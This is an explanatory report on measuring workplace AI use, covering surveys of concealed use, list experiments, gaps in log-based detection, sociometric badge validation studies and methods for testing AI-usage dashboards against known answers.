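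Other survey questions come closer to measuring whether staff avoid or work around their organization's AI. Of employees who used AI, 44% said they had done so in ways that broke their organization's policies or guidelines, and 61% said they had avoided revealing that they had used it. Excluding people who had done so "rarely", the figures are 31% and 42%. The survey was anonymous, but the University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that respondents may still have understated such behavior.

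Improper use was most common, at 67%, among employees whose organization had banned generative AI, compared with 33% where there was no policy. The report suggests that bans may be ineffective. But a ban also makes every use a violation, and some organizations may have introduced bans because they already had a problem with improper use. We therefore can't tell from this comparison what would happen if the insurer banned outside chatbots.

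Companies that sell workplace software publish many of the other figures on concealment:

- Ivanti, which sells IT management software, found that 32% kept their use of AI secret from their employer, as EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports.
- Slingshot, a maker of work-management software, found that 45% of employees kept their use quiet, according to BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*.
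- Gusto, a payroll company, found that 45% of US employees had used AI at work without telling their supervisors, according to EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*.
- Atlassian, which makes collaboration software, reports in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* that roughly three in four US knowledge workers are open about their use with managers and peers.

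These results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because keeping AI use secret is different from not mentioning it, and a person who once failed to tell a supervisor may usually be open about it. In Slingshot's survey, younger staff often feared that colleagues would judge them, while older staff commonly said they saw no need to disclose their use.

Figures from security vendors need more caution, since these companies sell protection against the problem they are measuring. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an IBM study in which one in five organizations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. IBM studied only organizations that had suffered some kind of breach, so the figure doesn't apply to employers in general. The paper also cites a vendor's estimate that security teams find only about a third of the AI in their organizations.

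### Whether people under-report their own use

Researchers sometimes ask people about their peers as well as themselves, on the theory that people aren't embarrassed to report what others do. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago both questions. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said their peers did. The researchers then asked other undergraduates to explain this gap. These students mostly cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the true figure is probably much closer to 90%, but acknowledges that the study had no record of actual use.

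The students may instead have overestimated their peers' use. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate how much their classmates drink, and AI on other people's laptops is easy to notice. The question's wording may also explain part of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% were students who believed that "the average student" used AI. If 60% of students really use it, the typical student is a user, so everyone could answer yes without lying or misjudging their peers.

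The study therefore gives the insurer a reason to distrust direct answers, but it doesn't show how much to adjust them. The bias might even run the other way at work, since Imas expects people to exaggerate their use where an employer encourages AI. That would fit the workers in Omni Calculator's survey who claimed to have used AI when they hadn't.

### What network and browser logs catch and miss

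The insurer could search its network and browser logs for use of AI services instead of asking people, within the legal limits on such monitoring. These logs are most useful when someone opens a public chatbot on a company laptop in the office, and they cover use elsewhere much less well.

| Where the AI is | Company network log | Company browser log |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on an office laptop | Usually records the connection | Records the visit |
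| The same chatbot on a company laptop at home | Misses it unless traffic passes through the company's network | Records the visit if the company manages the browser |
| Chatbot on a personal phone using mobile data | Misses it | Misses it |
| Chatbot on a home computer | Misses it | Misses it |
| AI built into other office software | Often can't separate it from ordinary use | Often can't separate it from ordinary use |
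| AI model running entirely on a laptop | Misses it, because nothing leaves the laptop | Usually misses it |

Work done through personal accounts can also be hard to detect. If the insurer pays for ChatGPT and Ana also has her own subscription, a log that records only the website's address may look the same whichever account she uses. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that 58% of employed users who pay for their own subscription use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, as do 38% of those on free plans. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists personal accounts and AI features inside business platforms among the main reasons that organizations lose track of AI use.

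A visit to a chatbot's website doesn't show that someone used it for work, since an employee may be planning a holiday during lunch. An employee who copies a complaint into a chatbot on her phone leaves no recorded visit, so a fall in chatbot traffic after a ban could mean that staff have stopped using outside AI or that they have switched devices.

Agents are harder to find because they need not run in a browser. A short script can send requests to a model and carry out commands on the laptop, while a network monitor shows only an encrypted connection. Software that looks for suspicious behavior on the laptop can mistake ordinary programs for agents, because installers and programming tools also contact remote services and run commands. Canale and Soulis tested two simple behavior-based rules on "behavioral twins", programs that behaved like agents but communicated with a service unrelated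 to AI, and the rules flagged every twin.

The researchers' own detector, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found all 12 test agents in most runs. They tested it on one computer with agents they had built, so the results are weak evidence of detection rates in a real company. When an AI provider shared internet infrastructure with other services, the detector could identify the connection only for the one to five minutes that the laptop kept a record of the provider's name. It caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three.

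If each hourly scan has an independent one-in-three chance of catching a running agent, eight scans would catch an agent that works all day at least once with a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. An agent that Carla runs for ten minutes on Friday afternoon could easily escape detection. When the detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge, without reading any content or blocking anything. The notice gives Carla a chance to explain that the agent belongs to an approved trial.

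### Estimating hidden use with a list experiment

A list experiment estimates how many people have done something sensitive without asking any of them to admit it. The insurer would randomly divide its staff into two groups and ask everyone how many statements on a list are true for them, but not which ones. One group sees three harmless statements:

- I worked from home at least once last month.
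- I spoke to a customer for more than half an hour last month.
- I attended a training session last month.

The other group sees the same three plus "I used an unapproved AI tool for work last month". Suppose the first group's average is 1.6 and the second group's is 2.0. Because the insurer assigned people at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.6 in both groups. The remaining 0.4 comes from the added statement, which raises a person's count by one if it is true and by nothing if it is false. The estimate is therefore 40%:

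estimated share = average with the sensitive statement − average without it

An employee who answers "2" could mean any two of the statements. An answer of "4" gives no such protection because it admits to all of them, so the harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person. But if almost none of them are true, a user of unapproved AI may worry that even a "1" looks suspicious.

*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used this technique to study attitudes at work, gives three assumptions behind it: researchers assign the lists at random, adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and people count the sensitive statement truthfully. The last assumption can fail if staff suspect a trick, as they may well do when a statement about unapproved AI appears beside one about training sessions. Bursztyn,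 Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that methods for reducing embarrassment can backfire by confusing people or making a subject seem more sensitive.

The method also needs many people, because variation in the harmless answers adds noise. Suppose the three harmless statements are true for 80%, 50% and 30% of staff, and all the answers are unrelated. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% estimate runs from about 23% to 57%. Asking the same 400 people directly would give an interval of about 35% to 45%, if they all answered honestly. The list experiment would need almost 5,000 people to match that. In a department of 40, its margin of error would exceed 50 percentage points, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

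Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid online studies, using a list experiment to measure AI use. When asked directly, 11.3% of one group said they had used AI to help complete a study. Everyone else answered two lists, one of which included the AI statement, a design that gets more information from each person. The list estimate was 14.2%, with an interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. The difference could easily be chance, so there was no clear sign that anonymity had made people more candid.

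The researchers also had ChatGPT histories from 408 other participants, which they matched to the times of the studies those people had completed. By this measure, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey group. If the 408 were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of the survey group would have used AI on a study, three times the list estimate, even if none of the less frequent users had.

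Dishonesty is only one possible reason for the gap between what people reported and what their histories show. AI had helped with 1% of the 408 people's submissions, and someone who used it twice in three years may have forgotten. A list experiment can make people less embarrassed to admit using AI, but it doesn't help them remember whether they did. The histories may also overstate the number of users. An AI classifier labeled which chats had contributed to a study, and with an average of about 1,750 submissions per person, a single mistake could make a non-user look like a user.

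Indirect questions can also miss rule-breaking by people who don't know the rules. A researcher whom Kapoor interviewed about AI cheating among students called the study's indirect estimates conservative, partly because students had to recognize that their use was not allowed. The insurer's staff may not know which tools it has approved either, so a better statement for its list would be "I used an AI tool other than Microsoft 365 Copilot for work last month", provided that Copilot is the only tool it has approved.

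## What did wearable sensors in offices teach about measuring behavior?

Before employers could count AI prompts, researchers used sociometric badges to collect detailed records of office life. People wore them as they moved around, so they could capture conversations that didn't take place on a computer. The badges are useful here mainly because independent researchers tested them against known answers, for example by playing them a scripted conversation and counting the turns they recorded. Few published tests of AI usage dashboards are as direct.

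### From signal to collaboration

The badges developed from electronic name tags. The Active Badge of 1992 broadcast its wearer's identity by infrared so that doors could open and telephone calls could follow the wearer automatically. The MIT Media Laboratory later built badges for studying behavior, and Sociometric Solutions, now Humanyze, sold them. *Sensible Organizations* (Olguín Olguín, Waber and colleagues, 2009) describes a version that weighed 110 grams and had four main sensors.

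| Sensor | What it picks up | What researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared | The identity number of a badge directly in front, up to about a meter away | Two people are face to face |
| Bluetooth | Badges in any direction, within roughly 10 meters, and the strength of each signal | Two people are near each other |
| Microphone | Features of sound such as loudness, averaged so that nobody can recover the words | Someone is speaking |
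| Accelerometer | Movement in three directions | Someone is sitting, walking or running |

Each badge sent out its number by infrared every two seconds. The researchers calculated face-to-face time by multiplying the number of consecutive detections by two seconds, so 15 detections counted as 30 seconds of interaction. An employer might then add up the seconds and treat the total as a measure of collaboration, although the badges only detected each other.

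Each step in this chain adds an assumption. If Ana and Ben stood facing each other in an elevator for half a minute without speaking, their badges could record 30 seconds of interaction. If they sat side by side for an hour correcting a letter, the infrared sensors might record nothing. On the first step, Olguín Olguín and colleagues write only that a detection means an interaction "may occur".

Researchers had 22 employees in the marketing division of a German bank wear sensor badges for 20 working days. Employees with more colleagues nearby exchanged less email (a correlation of −0.55), the opposite of what the researchers expected. If this is typical, an employer who uses email to measure all communication will underestimate how much people communicate when they mostly talk.

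The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. With 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.79 to −0.17. The division also occupied two floors. The average employee on one floor had 15 colleagues within easy reach each day and exchanged 38 emails in the month, compared with 4 colleagues and 96 emails on the other. Much of the correlation may reflect other differences between the floors, such as how often people were away from their desks.

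The researchers also changed their definition of "nearby" during the analysis. They had planned to use Bluetooth to identify each person's office and conversation, but the signals traveled too far, so they counted two people as nearby if their badges detected each other for more than 15 minutes in an hour. The rule is sensible, but another threshold might have produced a different correlation.

The final steps in processing the data can matter as much as the sensors. To measure "total communication", Olguín Olguín and colleagues combined infrared detections with emails, after scaling each so that the highest monthly figure for any pair was 1. They acknowledged they could not justify any particular weighting. The combined total correlated at −0.48 with job satisfaction scores, although neither source showed this relationship on its own.

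The researchers concluded that people who communicated more were less satisfied. But their survey scale ran from 1 for "very high" to 5 for "very low". Unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, the negative correlation means that more communication went with higher satisfaction.

### Tests with known answers

*The Promise and Perils of Wearable Sensors in Organizational Research* (Chaffin, Heidl and colleagues, 2015) reports four validation studies of the commercial badges. In the first, the researchers began by mounting 24 badges on two boards instead of on people. They placed the boards between 1 and 40 meters apart and tried obstacles such as a wall, a window and a coat. If the badges were perfect, these conditions would explain all the variation in detections.

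For Bluetooth, the conditions explained 59% of the variance, and consistent differences between badges explained another 8%. Some badges detected each other from 40 meters away, and the signal often passed through walls. Infrared was much more consistent, with conditions explaining 94% of the variance and badge differences only 0.3%. But the infrared sensors detected almost nothing at 2 meters and nothing beyond that, although people often talk at distances of 3 or 4 meters.

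To test the microphones, the researchers pointed 24 badges at a loudspeaker and compared two tones with background noise. Differences between the sounds explained 67% of the variance in recorded volume, and differences between badges explained 23%, so two people speaking equally loudly could get quite different readings. A measure restricted to the lower frequencies of the human voice was better, with 94% of the variance coming from the sounds and 4% from the badges.

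The second study tested whether the badges could tell who was speaking. Four students sat 1.5 meters apart and read from a script in which one person spoke for 30 seconds of each minute and the others for 10 seconds each. Estimates from the algorithm that the badge's maker recommended had a correlation of only 0.15 with true speaking time, which could easily be due to chance. Chaffin and colleagues then tried all eight available combinations of settings, and the best one reached 0.36, which explains only about 13% of the variance in speaking time. Even that result is probably too favorable, because the researchers chose the settings using the same conversations they used to test them.

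One part of the third study tested whether speaking time predicts who emerges as a leader. It covered 205 people in 43 newly formed teams. From the same recordings, the recommended algorithm calculated that the average person had spoken for 506 seconds, and the tuned one calculated 230. Speaking time correlated with teammates' ratings of leadership at −0.03 under the recommended algorithm and 0.14 under the tuned one. A researcher using only the recommended settings might have concluded that speaking time is unrelated to leadership.

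Speech results were better in the fourth study, in which members of a university research team wore badges during their ordinary work. Over 12 meetings of roughly an hour, both algorithms' results correlated at 0.53 with participants' ratings of who had dominated the conversation. This comparison was easier in one way, because it used only the rank order of speakers in each meeting, and the maker had updated the badge's internal software since the scripted test. Chaffin and colleagues think the longer recordings also helped, because some kinds of error shrink as data accumulate.

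### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Suppose Ana and Ben each spend exactly 60 minutes a day near colleagues. Each badge gets the daily total wrong by a random amount, typically about 10 minutes, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Ben's badge is also more sensitive, which adds 6 minutes every day. Over n days, the average for either of them is:

average recorded time = true time + the badge's constant error + the average of the random errors

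The random errors mostly cancel, so the last term shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n. After 100 days, the typical random error in the average has fallen from 10 minutes to 1. The average still includes Ben's extra 6 minutes a day, which have added ten hours to his total.

On the first day, random error would probably hide the difference between the badges. After 100 days, an analyst would find a statistically significant difference between Ana and Ben and might describe Ben as more sociable. More data would only make the analyst more confident in this mistake.

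This is why Chaffin and colleagues worry more about the 8% of variance that came from differences between badges than about random misses. A person with a sensitive Bluetooth sensor will always seem more central to the office network than they are. The share could be higher in a real office. The laboratory distances ranged from 1 to 40 meters, which created large true differences for the badges to detect. Colleagues on the same floor may differ much less, in which case badge differences would make up more of the total variance.

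An employer could reduce the problem by giving everyone a random badge each morning. Ben would get the sensitive one on some days and Ana on others, so the constant error would become random and mostly cancel out. Comparing Ben with himself before and after a change also works if he keeps the same badge, because the extra 6 minutes appear in both periods.

Neither approach helps with errors that come from the person or the job. If Ana always wears her badge under a thick coat because her desk is near the door, giving her a different badge won't remove the error.

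### Clocks that disagreed

Some errors appear only when software compares two badges. Kayhan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How honest are the signals?*, synchronized ten badges as the manual instructed, then played them a steady tone at exactly 11:07:00. All ten clocks were almost three minutes fast, and they differed by up to 35 seconds. When the researchers repeated the test on another day, the largest difference was 12 seconds. The gap between a given pair of badges also changed, so researchers could not correct for it by measuring it once.

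A clock error of a few seconds matters little for counting how many hours Ana spends near other people in a month, but it matters a great deal for measuring conversation, where turns may last only a few seconds. Suppose Ana asks a question that takes five seconds, and Ben then replies. If his sensor's clock is five seconds behind hers, the recordings show his reply starting at the same time as her question, and the software counts it as an interruption.

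Kayhan and colleagues tested how well the badges measured conversation by having two laptops talk to each other in computer-generated voices, with a badge below each loudspeaker. The software greatly overcounted every feature of the conversation that the researchers checked.

| Feature | True number, female voice | Recorded | True number, male voice | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns taken | 6 | 54 | 6 | 67 |
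| Speaking segments | 8 | 92 | 8 | 54 |
| Successful interruptions | 1 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Unsuccessful interruptions | 1 | 53 | 1 | 45 |

A second pair of badges was no more accurate, recording 62 and 79 turns. In a study of teamwork, these counts would have made a fairly orderly conversation look like a heated argument.

The researchers suggest that unsynchronized clocks are a partial cause. Another may be that each microphone could pick up both voices. When the researchers first put five badges in front of each loudspeaker, the software classified all the speech as overlapping.

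The badges' "mirroring" score, which rates how closely two people's movements match from 0 to 1, had a similar problem. Kayhan and colleagues taped the badges into a block, left it still, strapped it to a vibrating massage chair and carried it on a treadmill. The badges moved together throughout, so their scores should have been close to 1, but the average was 0.10. The raw movement readings from any two badges had a correlation of at least 0.92, so the sensors had recorded the movement well and the misleading scores came from the maker's software.

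Kayhan and colleagues therefore recommend working from the raw data. Researchers can play a tone at the start of each session and use it to line up the recordings afterward. This doesn't fix the manufacturer's scores, because its software calculates them before anyone can correct the times.

They also recommend standardizing volume by badge, which means subtracting each badge's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removed the differences between badges in their test, where every badge recorded the same sounds. In an office, a badge's average also depends on how loudly its wearer talks, so standardizing would remove real differences between people along with the differences between badges. An analyst could still see when Ana was louder than usual, but not whether she was louder than Ben.

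A third remedy was to train new speech-recognition models on part of the conversation. For 97% of the remaining seconds, the best model correctly identified whether the female voice was speaking alone. Always guessing that it was not would have been correct for 65%. With the new models, the turn counts fell to 13 and 14, still about twice the true number. Results in an office would probably be worse, because the models had learned from seconds scattered throughout the same short conversation, held in a quiet room between two artificial voices.

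### How close counts as close?

Bluetooth readings on these badges measure signal strength rather than distance, and usually lie between about −90 (weak) and −40 (strong). Readings from two badges kept 1.4 meters apart can cover almost this whole range. Researchers still have to choose a cut-off and ignore all weaker signals.

Chaffin and colleagues tested several cut-offs in two settings. In a laboratory, 235 people worked in teams in separate rooms. Only the observers moved between rooms, and the test was whether the badge data could identify them. In the field, members of the university research team wore badges for six weeks and reported each week how long they had spent with each colleague.

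| Weakest signal counted | Correlation with being an observer | Correlation with self-reported time together |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| −85 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| −80, the maker's recommendation | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| −75 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| −70 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The correlation with self-reports roughly halved between the loosest cut-off and the strictest, with the same badges, people and weeks. But a loose cut-off isn't always best. In the laboratory, a cut-off of −90 created false links between people in different rooms, and −70 missed real links between teammates. A cut-off of −75 gave the most accurate map of who had been with whom. The maker's recommended value was not the best for any of these purposes.

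The self-reports were an imperfect standard too. Two people's reports of how long they had spent together correlated at only 0.48. If their errors were independent, even a perfect badge could correlate at only about 0.8 with the average of the two answers. The self-reports and badges also differed in what they counted as time together. Two graduate students spent at least three hours a week in a professor's class, which the badges recorded but the self-reports apparently left out.

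Some readings made sense only to someone who knew the office. One undergraduate appeared to spend an extraordinary amount of time in the laboratory because the student had left their sensor badge there, switched on.

Later work made this local knowledge part of the method. Müller, Meneses and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor-based proximity metrics for team research*, studied 80 people in nine research and development teams, three each from universities, research laboratories and a private company. Participants wore badges for five working days and reported how often they asked each colleague for advice and socialized with them outside work. The researchers then looked for the signal strengths that best matched each kind of relationship.

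Across all the teams, counting nearly all signals, however weak, gave the best match with friendship (a correlation of 0.52), while counting only strong signals gave the best match with advice (0.42). Matusik and colleagues had found the reverse two years earlier in another research organization, which is evidence against a general rule that people stand close together for advice and are friends at a distance.

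The correlation between Bluetooth detections and advice reached 0.61 in the universities but never exceeded 0.34 in the research laboratories. Differences between the workplaces may explain this. Academics often had their own offices and spent part of the week teaching, so two who were close together had probably arranged to meet. Laboratory staff might stand side by side all afternoon because that was where the microscopes were, so their being close together was a poor sign of advice.

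The evidence for these differences is thin, since there were only three teams in each kind of workplace and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had also searched a wide range of signal strengths for the best match, which tends to exaggerate the highest correlations. Still, the practical advice from Müller and colleagues seems sound. They recommend collecting other kinds of evidence alongside the sensor data, and accepting that sensors may be unable to measure the relationship of interest in some workplaces. An analyst who knows the seating plan, the teaching timetable and the location of shared equipment can at least tell which meetings people chose.

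### Measuring an office before and after its walls came down

The best-known badge study, *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018), followed a large company that moved its headquarters staff from cubicles to an open floor of the same size, hoping they would talk more. Fifty-two employees, about 40% of those affected, volunteered to wear badges for 15 working days before the move and another 15 about three months later. Personnel data showed no sign that the volunteers differed from the rest.

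The software recorded a face-to-face interaction when three conditions were true at once:

- The badges faced each other, with an unbroken infrared line of sight.
- The microphones detected alternating speech.
- The badges were within 10 meters of each other.

The interaction ended when any condition had failed for more than five seconds.

After the move, face-to-face time fell by 72%, from 5,266 minutes per person over the 15 days to 1,492. The volunteers also sent one another 56% more emails and 67% more instant messages. At a second company, 100 employees wore badges for eight weeks before and eight weeks after a similar redesign. Their face-to-face time fell by 67% or 71%, depending on the statistical model, while email rose by 22% or 50%. Neighboring desks there were about 2 meters apart in both layouts.

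Bernstein and Turban think people withdrew because everyone on the floor could see them. An employee who sees a colleague at her desk may email her rather than talk in front of others.

Removing walls could also change what the badges detect. In a cubicle, a visitor may stand in the entrance while the occupant turns to face them, which suits an infrared sensor with a range of about a meter. At an open table, people may talk side by side or across their monitors, turning their heads but not their chests. They may also speak more quietly, or their neighbors' voices may make it harder for the software to recognize alternating speech. These changes would reduce the recorded interaction time even if people talked as much as before. Bluetooth signals would travel more freely without walls, but the badges would still not record an interaction unless the other two conditions were also met.

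A simple formula shows how large such an effect would need to be:

recorded time after ÷ recorded time before = change in detection × change in behavior

The left side is 1,492 ÷ 5,266, or 0.28. If the badges detected conversations equally well in both layouts, real conversation fell by 72%. If their detection rate was a third lower in the open office, the drop was about 58%, and if it was half as high, the drop was about 43%. The detection rate would have had to fall by 72% to explain the whole result. That seems unlikely, but it is not impossible for a rule that requires three sensors to agree.

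Bernstein and Turban checked how much the result depended on their rule for identifying an interaction. They shortened the maximum distance one meter at a time, changed the length of the gap that ended an interaction, and tried other speech patterns, and found similar results. They also compared each person with themselves over time, which removes constant differences between badges if each person kept the same badge.

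These checks make it unlikely that the 10-meter limit or the five-second gap produced the drop. They don't settle whether the new furniture affected the sensors, because the paper reports no results without the infrared condition. It also doesn't report having observers watch a sample of conversations in each layout to count how many the badges detected. Even a few hours of observation before and after the move would have let the researchers estimate the change in detection.

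The starting figure is also puzzlingly high. It amounts to 5.8 hours of face-to-face interaction per person per day, even though the badges had to be close together and facing each other, and most people on the floor weren't wearing one. The paper's table of results describes a looser measure, "proximity of individuals combined with spoken words by at least one party". Under that definition, Ana could add to her total by talking on the phone near a colleague. Counting every pair in a meeting separately would also raise the total. It is unclear which definition produced the 72%, and the infrared problem would affect only the stricter one.

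The estimated drop at the first company is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 600 minutes, or 11% of the original 5,266, to more than all of it.

The email and message records are the best evidence that behavior changed, because company servers count messages the same way with or without walls. But these records don't confirm the size of the drop in conversation. PBS's *Here's proof that open office layouts don't work* reports that digital correspondence rose almost as much as conversation fell, which is true only of the percentages. The average volunteer lost about 63 hours of recorded conversation and sent 66 more emails and 99 more instant messages, or roughly one email and one or two instant messages for each lost hour. Some of the lost conversation may not have needed replacing, and some may have continued undetected by the badges.

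Everyone at the first company moved at the same time, so no group stayed in cubicles for comparison. The similar result at the second company makes a coincidence less likely. PBS adds that the effect may depend on the style of open office, and both companies used rows or tables of desks without dividers.

In an interview with the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, Bernstein said the study would not have been possible without his friend Ben Waber, who co-founded the badge's maker, Humanyze, and was its chief executive. Waber also co-wrote the German bank study. Kayhan and colleagues note that the evidence supporting the badges had come mainly from people involved in developing them, though Waber's involvement doesn't show that either result is wrong.

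The evidence makes it likely that people in these two companies talked less face to face after the walls came down, but the 72% figure is much less certain.

### Badges and AI logs

Software can distort comparisons between people just as an overly sensitive badge can. If Carla uses an editor that reports every suggestion and a colleague uses a tool that reports only some of them, Carla will look more dependent on AI however long the company collects data. In an extreme case, GitHub's command-line tool for a time reported no suggested lines at all. Because the cause is a setting or software version rather than a microphone, a company can often find it by checking which tools people have installed. Comparing Carla with her own earlier record helps only if her tools stay the same.

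Thresholds cause the same trouble in studies of AI use as in studies of wearable sensors. Microsoft's definitions of a power user and Young's twelve-turn rule divide a continuous range of behavior, much as a Bluetooth cut-off does. The nine research teams suggest that one threshold may not suit every department. Long sessions might usually mean that the insurer's programmers are doing deep work but that its complaints staff are stuck.

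Customers usually cannot inspect the processing either. The badge's internal software recorded a steady 170-hertz tone as 307 hertz, and researchers learned how badly the mirroring score worked only by taping badges together. An employer that buys a dashboard that labels tasks automatically is in a similar position, but it can run the same kind of test on a session whose correct labels it already knows.

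Redesigning the software can have the same double effect as redesigning the office. If GitHub made Copilot's Copy button larger, more programmers might click it instead of pressing Ctrl+C. The acceptance rate would then rise even if they used the same amount of the AI's code.

Logs avoid most of the other problems with badges. Clicks don't depend on signal strength, so walls don't affect them. A central service that records both the prompt and the response can time them with the same clock, though the 35-second problem may return if the insurer combines Copilot's records with those of another system. Logs can also preserve the text, so if a dashboard shows that Ana "overruled" the assistant, a reviewer with access can read what happened. That was impossible with badges that deliberately discarded speech, but it means staff lose some of the privacy those badges protected.

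Collecting data for longer helps less with logs than it did with badges. If a badge randomly missed half of Ana's conversations, a few months of data would still give a useful picture, but a year of the assistant's logs would miss her corrections just as a week of logs would.

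## How can an organization check that its AI measures are valid?

An employer can test its AI measures against known answers, much as researchers tested the badges. Suppose a vendor sells the insurer a model that reads staff's conversations with the assistant and labels some of them "full delegation". The dashboard reports that 34% of the complaints team's conversations have this label. Before acting on the number, the insurer can check it in five steps:

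1. State the concept that the label should capture.
2. Test the label on staged sessions where the truth is known.
3. Compare it with independent evidence from real work.
4. Check that it doesn't merely track workload or job type.
5. See whether it predicts quality or errors.

Doing these checks in order saves money. An organization needs a definition of full delegation before it can stage an example, and it has no reason to commission an expensive expert review of real letters if the label fails on staged sessions.

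### Stating the concept

"Full delegation" could mean that the assistant wrote every word, that it made every decision, or that the employee sent the result unread. The insurer might define it as asking for a complete letter and, within the conversation, neither supplying nor changing any decision about the refund or the appeal deadline. The definition covers only the conversation because the model can't see the corrections Ana makes in her email program, so even a perfect count of full delegation would not measure over-reliance.

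Small differences in the concept being measured can change the answer considerably. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work, depending on the wording. One reason may be that people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

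Two reviewers should then label the same conversations separately, to see whether the definition is clear enough to apply. Some of their agreement will be luck. If each reviewer picked 20% of conversations at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

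Agreement on 90% of conversations gives a kappa of 0.69, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on 70% gives a kappa of only 0.06, in which case the insurer would have to rewrite the definition before attributing any errors to the model.

### Staged sessions and classifier error

Next, volunteers act out scripted conversations, only some of which are full delegation. The script should include cases the model is likely to misclassify. For example, Ana might make every decision herself, put them all in one detailed prompt, and get back a single long answer. Ben might leave every decision to the AI but send six short messages that look like a discussion.

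Suppose the model catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The share it reports is then:

observed share = catch rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The table applies this to the complaints team and to a claims department where staff delegate just as often. The claims staff write short prompts based on templates, so the model wrongly flags 30% of the conversations in which they don't delegate.

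| | Complaints | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| True share of full delegation | 20% | 20% |
| True cases caught | 90% of 20% = 18% | 90% of 20% = 18% |
| Other conversations wrongly flagged | 20% of 80% = 16% | 30% of 80% = 24% |
| Share on the dashboard | 34% | 42% |

A manager would see an eight-point difference between departments that behave identically. The flags are also unreliable for judging individual conversations, since 16 of every 34 in the complaints team are mistakes.

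If the insurer knows the error rates, it can work backward:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (34 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 20%, for complaints and (42 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), also 20%, for claims. Applying the complaints team's error rates to claims would give 31%, so each department needs its own test.

The corrected figure is only as precise as the error rates. If the insurer estimates the 20% false-alarm rate from 100 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. The true share could then be from 8% to 27%, even if the other two numbers are exact. With 1,000 conversations, the range for the true share narrows to about 17% to 23%. Volunteers following a script may also show the behavior more clearly than staff do at work, so reviewers should label a random sample of real conversations too.

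### A testbed with a simulated analyst

Because staging thousands of sessions with people would be expensive, Li and Nakahara (2026) simulated them in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*. In their testbed, an analyst and an AI agent search data from a semiconductor factory for the sensors that best distinguish failed production runs. The agent proposes a chart of several sensors, and the analyst accepts, rejects or modifies it. The researchers used statistical analysis to choose eight sensors as the correct answer, which they call a proxy because nobody knows the true causes of the failures.

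The analyst is a program with three settings: how many of the correct sensors it can identify, how readily it accepts proposals, and how much it explores alternatives. The researchers chose the settings, so they knew roughly what value each measure should have. They ran 4,980 sessions and calculated four measures from the event log and the list of correct sensors.

| Measure | Question | What it detected |
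|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Do analyst and agent together beat each of them alone? | Yes in 34.7% of combinations of settings, all with analysts who knew few or none of the correct sensors; never when the agent's proposals were random |
| Intervention efficiency | How much does each correction by the analyst improve the result? | Improvement leveled off after 8 corrections with the real agent and 16 with random proposals |
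| Appropriate reliance | Does the analyst accept good proposals and reject bad ones? | Acceptance of bad proposals rose from 0% to 100% as the researchers made the analyst more accepting |
| Knowledge retention | Does the agent need less correction in later sessions? | Corrections fell from 2.18 to 0.70 over five sessions if the agent kept the analyst's earlier judgments, and rose from 1.95 to 2.47 if it did not |

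The last comparison shows why a control is useful. Each session used a different block of data, containing between 11 and 44 failures, so corrections might have fallen only because the later blocks were easier. The agent without a memory worked on the same blocks and did not need fewer corrections in later sessions.

The reliance measure worked best for analysts who knew none of the correct sensors. More expert analysts rejected good proposals at nearly the same rate regardless of how accepting the researchers made them, so an employer might fail to detect under-reliance among its experts. Complementarity, meaning that the analyst and AI together outperform either alone, depended on how the researchers scored a chart. Raising the combined weight of readability and scale from 0.40 to 0.60 increased the share of combinations showing complementarity from 34.7% to 67%.

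Li and Nakahara state that no one has tested whether the measures are useful for studying real analysts, who learn and can fixate on an early idea. Like Young's simulated cohorts, their simulated analyst varied only in ways that its designers had chosen. Testing measures on a simulated analyst is still worthwhile, because a measure that can't detect blind acceptance in a program designed to accept blindly is unlikely to detect it in Ben.

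### Perceived and measured speed

To test a measure on real work, the insurer needs evidence from a source whose errors differ from the measure's. Staff are the obvious source, and a METR trial shows which of their answers are reliable.

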